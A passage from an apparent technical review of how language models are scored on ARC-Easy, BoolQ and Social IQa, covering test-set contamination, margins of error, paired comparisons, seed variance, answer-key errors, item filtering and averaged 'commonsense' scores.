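Lee and colleagues choose the method separately for each question. They trained a classifier, a small model that sorts items into groups, to predict which method would suit a question better.

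They first tried hand-written rules. For example, the rules sent questions that ask "which" of several things to joint scoring, and sentences to be completed to separate scoring. On ARC-Easy, this lowered scores by an average of 1.44 points compared with using the better single method for all items. They then trained the classifier on the models' results, using whichever format had led to a correct and more confident answer. This raised the average by 0.37 points on ARC-Easy and 0.07 on SIQA, too little to matter in practice. They did not test BoolQ.

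The gains were much larger on other benchmarks, including 7.4 points on PIQA, a two-option test of practical know-how. But these results may be flawed. According to the paper, the classifier's input includes "the index of the answer", which seems to mean the position of the correct option. If a model always gave the same letter, a classifier with this information could raise the score by choosing joint scoring whenever that letter was right.

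The published scores fit this explanation. On PIQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6% with joint scoring and 81.2% with separate scoring. If it always gave the same letter, a classifier that knew the answers could use joint scoring for the 51.6% of items where the letter was right and separate scoring for the rest. The expected score would be

51.6 + 48.4 × 0.812 ≈ 90.9%

The reported score was 91.0%. The large gains may therefore come from access to the answers rather than from choosing a format that suits each question.

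## Test items in the training data

A model can also score well because it learned the answers in training. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, is a risk for any public benchmark. A model may have been exposed to material from these three benchmarks in four ways, which affect its score very differently.

A test item distorts a model's score most when the training data contains the whole item with its answer. Anyone can download the datasets, and their items also appear in papers, blog posts and other benchmarks.

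ARC questions come from real exams, so they were in circulation before ARC existed. Schools, tutors and quiz sites post such questions, sometimes with the answers.

Most developers train on Wikipedia, so a model has often read BoolQ's passages, but not the questions or the answers in the key.

Finally, developers may train a model on the benchmarks' official training items, often as part of a larger collection of questions and instructions. This gives the model practice in the task without revealing the test items.

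### How researchers look for copies

The usual way to find test items in training data is to search for word sequences that appear in both. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI flagged a BoolQ item if any 13 consecutive words in it also appeared in the training data, and an ARC-Easy item if any 11 did. Under this rule, a BoolQ item can be flagged because the training data quotes one sentence from its Wikipedia passage.

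In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and count the item as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appear in the training text. Matches must be exact, so this method misses copies with small changes in wording.

Both methods require access to the training data, which few developers allow. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), only nine of 30 models came with enough information to judge the overlap. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published their own overlap statistics. For most models, outsiders can only search the web for an item and assume anything online may also be in the training data.

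### Why a high overlap can mean a small gain

To estimate how much an overlap raised a score, researchers compare the items that overlap with the training data and the "clean" items that don't. If *s* is the share of overlapping items, then

score on all items − score on clean items = *s* × (score on overlapping items − score on clean items)

The left side is the estimated gain from contamination. It depends on what the model was trained on as well as on how many items overlap. The table shows two invented benchmarks with 1,000 items each. The model gets 80% of the items right when it has not memorised the answers.

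| Found in the training data | Accuracy (%) | Items in benchmark A | Items in benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 80 | 900 | 0 |
| Question with its answer | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Nothing | 80 | 80 | 900 |

Without contamination, the model would score 80% on both benchmarks. Benchmark A has a 92% overlap with the training data, but contamination raises the model's score by only 0.4 points, to 80.4%. Benchmark B has a 10% overlap, and contamination raises the score by 2 points, to 82%. The 900 overlapping passages in A don't inflate its score, because the evaluator shows the model the passage anyway.

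OpenAI's rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three other reading benchmarks, but in every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the source text without the questions and answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that Llama models generally did worse on items whose question had appeared alone than on items whose question had appeared with the answer. They sometimes did even worse on the question-only items than on clean items.

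*Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and three Llama models had memorised BoolQ to some extent, because they predicted its text better than Wikipedia articles written after their training. But most of BoolQ's text comes from Wikipedia, so the result may show only that the models were trained on Wikipedia.

The comparison can also mislead because clean items may be easier or harder than the rest. On DROP, one of the three reading benchmarks, GPT-3 scored 7.5 points lower on the few clean items, although no answers seem to have leaked. OpenAI attributes the gap to the clean items being of a somewhat different kind.

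### Figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3

The GPT-3 paper covers ARC-Easy and BoolQ, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers BoolQ and Social IQa. The GPT-3 gains are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Benchmark | Items flagged (%) | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | ARC-Easy | 4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | BoolQ | 60 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3, three sizes (2024) | BoolQ | 96 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
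| Llama 3, three sizes (2024) | SIQA | 63 | 2.0 to 2.6 |

GPT-3 scored 77.5% on the 89 flagged ARC-Easy items and 69.8% on the others. With so few items, the margin of error is almost nine points, so the difference may be due to chance. On BoolQ, it scored about the same on flagged items (75.8%) as on clean ones (76.3%), which one would expect if the overlaps were mostly passages.

The Llama 3 gains are larger but probably overestimated, because for each benchmark Meta chose whichever threshold for flagging items produced the largest significant gain. On BoolQ, this left only 4% of the items as clean, or about 130 if Meta used the development set. A score on that few items has a margin of error of about seven points.

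The 63% for SIQA almost certainly overstates the share of copied items. Xu and colleagues searched large collections of web text for SIQA items and found less than 5% of them in any one collection. Meta's rule probably also matched ordinary phrases, which are common in SIQA's short descriptions of everyday events.

The gain on SIQA was also similar for all three models, although the largest has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the models had memorised the items, the largest should have gained much more. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), the source of Meta's method, found that larger Llama models usually benefit more from contamination. The paper also found no significant gain on SIQA for the older models it covered.

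### Exam questions on the web

The evidence of copying is much stronger for ARC-Easy. The table shows the percentage of sampled items that Xu and colleagues classed as contaminated. The figures for the 2025 crawls come from Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a web page where the team posts new results. Xu and colleagues did not check BoolQ.

| Text searched | ARC-Easy (%) | SIQA (%) |
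|---|---|---|
| The Pile, a training collection from 2020 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DCLM-baseline, filtered web text up to 2022 | 32.3 | 0.5 |
| Six general web crawls from 2025 | 5.4 to 9.5 | 0.1 to 4.4 |

ARC-Easy's contamination rate is highest in DCLM-baseline, a selection of high-quality pages from about ten years of web crawls. A single crawl covers less of the web, and much of it is junk that a filter would remove. A filter that favors educational pages probably keeps more exam questions, so filtering training text for quality can increase contamination.

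Xu and colleagues used a language model to check what the matching pages contained. Across all their benchmarks, 83% of the contaminated items in DCLM-baseline appeared with the answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and 11% appeared without an answer. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found an ARC-Easy question in another collection of educational web pages. The question asks which material would best insulate an icehouse. The page lists dried leaves, foam blocks, plastic wrap and rock salt, then moves on to the next question. A model trained on this page would have seen the correct option, foam blocks, but nothing to mark it as correct.

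In their 2026 audit, Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each question together with its answer and had GPT-5 judge whether the results contained the item. They found 39% of the ARC items, many of them on flashcard and tutoring sites, and almost none of the SIQA items. As with their other results, the ARC items could be from either set. The true rate for ARC is probably higher, because a check against human searches showed that their method missed many copies, though it was right 86% of the time when it reported one.

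Ten recent models averaged 90% on the ARC items found online and 87% on the rest. If memorisation caused the whole difference, it raised the average ARC score by about 0.39 × 3 ≈ 1.2 points. The effect may be smaller, because the questions teachers often repost may be standard ones that are easier even without memorisation. On SIQA, the models scored 100% on items found online and 80% on the others, but the 100% comes from a handful of items at most.

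Balepur and colleagues conclude that contamination tends to raise scores, since the models averaged 81% on items found online and 76% on the rest when all 12 benchmarks were pooled. On eight of the 12, however, the models did slightly worse on the items found online. The pooled result comes largely from MMLU and ARC, which had many items found online and higher scores on those items. Removing every item found online did not change the ranking of the ten models.

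### How many copies it takes

An experimenter can avoid the problem of easier items by choosing at random which ones to put in the training data. Bordt and colleagues did this with items from seven benchmarks. About a fifth of the items came from ARC-Easy, BoolQ and SIQA. They inserted the items with their correct answers, trained models from scratch, and compared accuracy on the inserted items with accuracy on 10,000 items they left out.

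| Parameters | Left out (%) | 4 copies (%) | 12 copies (%) | 144 copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of an item in the training data raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points. The researchers had trained these models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, an amount called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the study that recommended it. Most recent models are trained on far more, and further training on new text can erase the effect. When the researchers trained the smallest model on 15 times the recommended amount, 12 copies made no detectable difference.

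They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, partway through its training. Adding four copies of every item from ARC-Easy and three other benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average. After ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, its ARC-Easy score was no longer significantly higher than before the copies were added. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with items from the same seven benchmarks and again found that more copies had a larger effect and that models could forget them.

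A few copies of test items early in a long training run therefore probably don't matter much. Copies are a greater concern near the end of a run, or when the model is small and its training run is short. People often test such models on these benchmarks.

### Practice on the training items

A search for test items can't detect whether a model has trained on the official training items. Some researchers call such training "task contamination". It makes a comparison unfair if only one of the models has trained on those items.

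The advantage can be large, as the fine-tuned BERT-large's lead over the far bigger Gemma 3 27B on SIQA suggests. With practice, a model can learn what kind of answer the benchmark expects, which is useful but is little evidence of general ability. It can also learn the benchmark's annotation artefacts.

Some training items are also close to test items. Before their experiment, Bordt and colleagues removed questions that were too similar to one another, which eliminated about half of ARC-Easy. Their filter was strict, so many of the removed questions were not true duplicates. Questions can also overlap between benchmarks. The answer to both an ARC-Easy item about a toy boat and an MMLU item is that waves transfer energy, so a model can learn this answer from either item.

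Practice of this kind might explain an odd result in the 2024 tests by Gu and colleagues. With joint scoring, OLMo-7B-0424 scored 76.1% on SIQA and Llama 3 8B scored 70.2%. OLMo also led on CommonsenseQA, by 85.8% to 73.9%, and beat Llama 3 70B there (83.2%). But it scored lower than Llama 3 8B on each of the other eight benchmarks, by six points on average.

SIQA and CommonsenseQA both consist of questions that crowd workers wrote about everyday life, and both come with public training items. OLMo also loses its lead on SIQA with separate scoring, trailing Llama 3 8B by almost eight points. If OLMo simply knew more about people, it should have done better with both scoring methods. The pattern suggests that OLMo had learned to choose among listed answers to this kind of question.

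However, the model could have learned this from other multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and the scores can't show whether its training data included SIQA's own training items. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so researchers can check by searching it for those items.

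## How large a gap between two models has to be before it means something

OLMo's lead of almost six points over Llama 3 8B on SIQA is too large to be luck, so it needs an explanation. Many published gaps between models are only a point or two, which luck alone can produce.

### The error from the choice of items

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the size of this error. Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of all possible items correctly. Each item counts as 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. An item therefore lies 1 − *p* above the average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*. The average squared distance, called the variance, is

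*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging over *n* independent items makes the variance *n* times smaller. Its square root is the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In about 95% of samples, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, and this distance is the usual margin of error. If two models are tested on different items, the variances of their scores add, so the margin for the gap between them is about 1.4 times the margin for one score.

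| Items | Accuracy (%) | Margin for one score (points) | Margin for a gap, different items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy test set (2,376) | 80 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| BoolQ development set (3,270) | 80 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| SIQA development set (1,954) | 50 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| A sample of 1,000 items | 80 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The margin is widest at an accuracy of 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. At 97%, the margin for one ARC-Easy score is 0.7 points.

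Many papers compare models without any such margin. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports that a new type of model scored 37.0% on ARC-Easy and a somewhat larger model of the standard type scored 38.9%. The paper treats the gap as evidence for the larger model's greater capacity, because the larger model did better on most of the items where the two disagreed. But the higher-scoring model always does better on most of those items, however small its lead. At this score level, a gap would have to exceed 2.8 points before we could expect it to hold with different items, and this one is 1.9 points.

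Evaluators sometimes save time by testing on a sample of the items, which widens the margin of error. *Arkios* withdrew an ARC-Challenge score of 43.4%, measured on 500 items, because the full set of 1,172 gave 41.6%. Normalisation could explain part of the difference, since nobody recorded which kind the first test used, but a random sample of 500 can easily miss the full score by that much.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, but items that share a text are not. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he took the grouping into account. On RACE, which has three or four questions per passage, it grew by a tenth. SIQA also has groups of items written about the same event. As an extreme case, suppose every event had three items and a model always got all three right or all three wrong. The 1,954 items would then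 count as only 651 independent ones, and the margin would rise from 2.2 points to 3.8. The real effect must be smaller, but 2.2 is probably a little too low.

### Comparing two models item by item

In practice, two models usually take the same test, so an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. A paired comparison makes use of this by looking only at the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. Here are invented results for 1,000 items:

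| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 750 | 60 |
| **Model A wrong** | 40 | 150 |

Model A scores 81% and model B 79%. The 900 items on which both are right or both are wrong don't favor either model. If the two were equally good, each of the other 100 items would be like the toss of a coin, and the difference between heads and tails in 100 tosses has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. The actual difference is 20, so

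*z* = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

By convention, researchers call a gap significant if *z* is above 1.96, because luck produces a gap that large only about 5% of the time. The *z* for Model A's lead is just above this threshold.

If the models had taken different items, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.8 points and *z* only 1.1, which is weak evidence. The same would be true if they took the same items but made their mistakes independently, since two models with 80% accuracy would then disagree on 32% of the items. In the example they disagree on only 10%, because mostly the same items are hard for both. If only A had been right on 170 items and only B on 150, the gap would still be two points, but *z* would be 1.1 even in a paired comparison.

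Readers of published scores can seldom count the disagreements, though evaluators easily can. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. The first column of margins in the table above therefore also applies to gaps, so when scores are around 80%, a lead on ARC-Easy should exceed about 1.6 points to be significant. By this rule, the GMT result has a *z* of about 1.9, just short of significance.

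The rule is only a rough guide for ARC-Easy, BoolQ and SIQA. Many of Wang's examples are programming and mathematics tests, on which a model generates its answer with some randomness, so it may get the same item right one time and wrong the next. On these three benchmarks, evaluators usually compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, which produces the same answer every time.

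Small real differences need surprisingly large tests. Let *d* be the share of items on which two models disagree and *δ* the true gap between them. To find a significant gap 80% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *δ*²

items, a simplified form of a formula from Miller. If the models disagree on 10% of the items, a true gap of two points requires about 1,960 items, which ARC-Easy and BoolQ have and SIQA almost has. A true gap of one point requires about 7,850, more than twice the size of BoolQ's development set.

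Testing on several benchmarks also makes it more likely that chance alone will produce a significant gap. If two equally good models are compared on all three, the probability of at least one gap significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, assuming the results are independent.

### Training the same model twice

A paired comparison can show that one finished model is better than another, but not that it was trained with a better method, because training twice with the same method gives two different models. The starting parameters are random, and usually so is the order of the training text. A number called the seed determines both.

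For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters. The models averaged 46.7% on Social IQa, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 points between runs. Two such models, trained on the same data and tested on the same items, will therefore differ by no more than 1.5 points in most cases. A longer test would even out random changes on single items, but it would not remove a shift that affects a whole run.

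The standard error of one of these SIQA scores is 1.1 points, twice the deviation between runs. Madaan and colleagues suggest that developers who compare training data can use the smaller figure to make finer distinctions. Wang objects that repeated runs on the same items can never reveal luck in the choice of items. This matters most to anyone who wants to know about a skill that extends beyond these 1,954 items. A claim that one training method is better than another has to allow for luck in both the runs and the choice of items.

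How much runs differ depends on the training and the test. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study on other tests, the variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar. When Wang compared models that differed only in their random seed, statistically significant gaps were more common than chance would explain on one set of factual questions and less common on HellaSwag.

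Even the last part of training can change a score. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes finishing the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times from the 90% point, each time on a different portion of the same kind of text. The three versions scored 75.1%, 73.9% and 73.8% on ARC-Easy, and 54.2%, 53.2% and 54.2% on Social IQa.

Scores also depend on the prompt, especially on how many solved examples it includes. Giving both models the same prompt removes some of this variation, but a prompt can still suit one model better than the other.

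### Which of the three separates models

Developers often choose training data by training a small model on each candidate dataset and comparing the models' scores. They then train a much larger model on the dataset that scored best, which assumes that the datasets would rank the same way at the larger size. Two studies from the Allen Institute for AI tested how often they do.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from four million to one billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of training text. They used three random seeds for every combination, for a total of 1,050 models. For each pair of collections, the one whose billion-parameter models had the higher average score counted as the winner. They then checked how often the scores of smaller models gave the same winner.

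ARC-Easy was the easiest of the ten benchmarks to predict. The scores of models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power predicted the winner fairly reliably. Social IQa was hard to predict at every model size, and small-scale results didn't help until the models had been trained past a certain point. On BoolQ, almost nothing predicted the winner except the scores of unfinished versions of the billion-parameter models. Even the billion-parameter models had barely learned the task, so their "true" ranking on BoolQ may have been mostly luck. For some collections, the scores of billion-parameter models on most benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to two points between seeds.

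Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explained these differences with a ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = (best score − worst score) / (standard deviation between late checkpoints)

The signal is the spread of scores among models trained with similar amounts of computing power. The noise is how much one model's score moves between its last few checkpoints, the versions saved during training. The researchers divide both by an average score so that they can compare different measures. If the best and worst of 25 models score 65% and 50%, and a typical model's score moves by 0.75 points between checkpoints, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. To check that checkpoints are a fair measure of noise, the researchers trained 20 more models with different seeds or data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between those runs.

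The table shows the ratio for billion-parameter models. It also shows the share of the 300 possible pairs of collections for which results from 150-million-parameter models identified the right winner. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. The last two columns repeat the analysis using the probability a model gives the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Right winner, accuracy (%) | Ratio, probability | Right winner, probability (%) |
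|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0 | 64.6 | 93.0 |
| SIQA | 5.5 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 80.0 |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 47.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

ARC-Easy is the best of the three for comparing small models. On SIQA and BoolQ, picking the training data with the higher small-scale accuracy would have worked about as well as picking at random. The two studies are not independent, because Heineman and colleagues used the models from *DataDecide*. In these studies, a small model's ARC-Easy score predicts only a larger model's ARC-Easy score, and training text full of school science could raise both without improving anything else.

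Switching from accuracy to probability helps on SIQA because accuracy misses some improvements. If the correct answer moves from a distant second to a close second, its probability goes up but accuracy stays the same. On BoolQ, the ratio becomes very high while the predictions remain poor. A model can probably raise the probability of the correct answer just by learning that "yes" or "no" comes next, without using the passage.

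A benchmark with more items isn't always better at ranking models. In the same study, 1,000 items from ARC-Easy predicted the winner more often than the 14,000 items of MMLU. Heineman and colleagues found that most benchmarks improved with size up to about 1,000 items, and that some gained little after that.

The three benchmarks come out in almost the reverse order when the task is to predict a large model's score rather than to rank models. The team extrapolated the scores of OLMo 2 13B from models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The predictions were off by 5.1 points on ARC-Easy, 4.1 on BoolQ and only 0.5 on SIQA, according to the results table, although the paper's text puts the SIQA error at 2–3%. SIQA scores evidently rise regularly with model size, but they differ too little between training collections to rank the collections reliably. On ARC-Easy, predictions that are too high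 or too low by a similar amount for every collection leave the order of the collections unchanged.

For larger models, Heineman and colleagues calculated the ratio from at least eight open models of each size, made by different developers. These ratios can't be compared with the 21.0 for ARC-Easy above, which comes from models that differed only in their training text.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
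|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| SIQA | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

All three benchmarks separate large models less well than small ones. On SIQA, the spread between the best and worst models is 12% of the average score for small models and less than 3% for large ones, while the noise is almost the same. At 32 billion parameters, the whole range of SIQA scores is only twice the standard deviation of a single model's scores across its late checkpoints.

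### Near the limit of the answer key

By 2024, Llama 3 70B reached 97.7% on ARC-Easy, 91.7% on BoolQ and 78.9% on Social IQa with joint scoring. The best scores of 2025 and 2026 are hard to establish because reports on the strongest models, such as Gemma 4's, tend to leave these benchmarks out.

Smaller instruction-tuned models have little room left to improve on ARC-Easy. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), six of them, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 87.8% and 94.3% without solved examples. Step-by-step reasoning raised none of these scores by more than 0.2 points and lowered two by more than a point, whereas it raised Llama 3 8B's score on RACE by more than 15 points. Base models have more room to improve. In *Think Twice*, recent open base models with up to about 12 billion parameters score between 66% and 85% on ARC-Easy.

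Near the top of the scale, errors in the answer key start to matter. If the key is wrong for a share *e* of the items, then

accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *w*

where *r* is the share of the sound items that a model gets right and *w* is the share of the wrong keys that it matches. On BoolQ, which has only two options, matching a wrong key means giving the wrong answer.

Suppose 5% of BoolQ's keys are wrong. Model A gets 97% of the sound items right and matches 10% of the wrong keys, while model B gets 95% right and matches 60%:

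A: 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 92.7
B: 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 60 ≈ 93.3

Model B is worse at reading comprehension but scores higher. It could have learned the errors in the answer key from copies of the test, or from training items that the same annotators labeled. It could also misinterpret questions in the same way the annotators did.

Nobody knows BoolQ's error rate well enough to say whether it affects scores above 90%, such as Llama 3 70B's. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, Llama 3 70B could still gain more than six points by answering more questions correctly. If 10% are wrong, it must already be matching some of the wrong answers.

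When Palta and colleagues checked SIQA answer keys against new human answers, the majority disagreed with about 11% of the keys. Llama 3 70B scored 21 points below 100%, so about half of that gap may be out of reach for a model that answers as most people would. On ARC-Easy, Gu and colleagues measured 98.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, which corresponds to about 29 wrong answers on the full test set. If a few of those 29 items have incorrect keys, they account for much of the remaining possible improvement.

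### Removing the items that every strong model gets right

One response to a benchmark that has become too easy is to delete its easy items. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, did this to ARC, with the Easy and Challenge sets pooled, using seven strong open models:

1. If all seven models answer an item correctly with a probability above 80%, remove it, but keep a random tenth of these items.
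2. If all seven do so with the question hidden, remove the item as contaminated.
3. Group items with similar meanings, and remove a random half of each group.

The second step is a weak test of contamination because models can often work out the hidden question from the options, but it affected only 3% of the items. Together, the steps removed 69% of the pool, including 73% of the Easy set and 60% of the Challenge set, and left 1,097 of 3,530 items.

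The best model's score fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, but the ranking of 29 models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.951, meaning that about ten of the 406 pairs of models switched order. The filtered scores' correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' replies, was 0.845, compared with 0.783 before filtering and 0.774 for a random selection of the same size.

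Filtering saves computing time and makes the gaps between strong models look larger, but it adds no evidence about which is better. In the invented example of models A and B, suppose an evaluator deletes 600 of the 750 items that both get right. The scores fall to 52.5% and 47.5%, and the gap grows from two points to five. But the models still disagree on the same 100 items, 60 to 40, so *z* is still 2.0.

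Filtering can remove useful evidence about weaker models. Gemma 7B, one of the weakest models tested, got about 925 of the original items wrong, but only about 514 of those left after filtering. The filter had removed the other 400 or so, mostly because they were easy for stronger models. Those items are worth keeping when testing small models, which is what most people now use ARC-Easy for.

Gupta and colleagues warn that filtering may also raise the share of items with wrong answer keys. Seven good models will rarely all confidently choose the same wrong answer, so an item with a wrong key usually survives. If 35 of the 3,530 items had wrong keys and all survived, their share would rise from 1% to more than 3%.

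### One score for "commonsense"

Many reports average the three benchmarks, usually with several others, into a single "commonsense" score. One advantage of averaging is that independent errors partly cancel out. At the accuracies in the first table of this section, the average of the three scores has a margin of about 1.0 points, smaller than the margin for any one of them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, the three versions of one model differed by 1.3 points on ARC-Easy but by 0.2 points in their average over ten benchmarks.

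An average can also hide large differences. These are the scores of two models that Gu and colleagues tested in 2024 with separate scoring:

| Model | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | SIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 80.6 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 75.3 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 72.9 |

The two models have practically the same average, but Falcon leads by more than five points on school science and trails by about four on reading. Both gaps are larger than chance would easily explain. The reading gap would matter to someone choosing a model to answer questions about documents.

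The averages also start from a high floor. A program that guesses on ARC-Easy and SIQA and always answers "yes" on BoolQ averages 40%. Applying the floor correction from the first section before averaging gives Falcon 52% and StableLM2 54%, which turns the tie into a small lead for StableLM2. The correction nearly doubles the weight of BoolQ, including its noise, relative to SIQA, because BoolQ has only 38 points above the floor and SIQA has almost 67.

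Averaging the three scores with equal weights doesn't give the benchmarks equal influence on the result. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, scores rise by 16.0 points on ARC-Easy, 19.2 on BoolQ and 6.0 on SIQA. SIQA, the only one of the three that mainly tests common sense, therefore accounts for about 15% of the rise in the average. Among very small models, BoolQ can dominate differences in the average, because switching from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" adds eight points to it.

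In longer lists of benchmarks, each benchmark's weight in the overall score depends on how the evaluator groups them. *Byte Language Models* averages ARC-Easy with the Challenge set, then averages the result with 20 other tasks to get its question-answering score. ARC-Easy therefore has a weight of 1/42 and SIQA 1/21. A four-point gain on ARC-Easy is well above that benchmark's margin of error, but it raises the overall score by 0.1 points.
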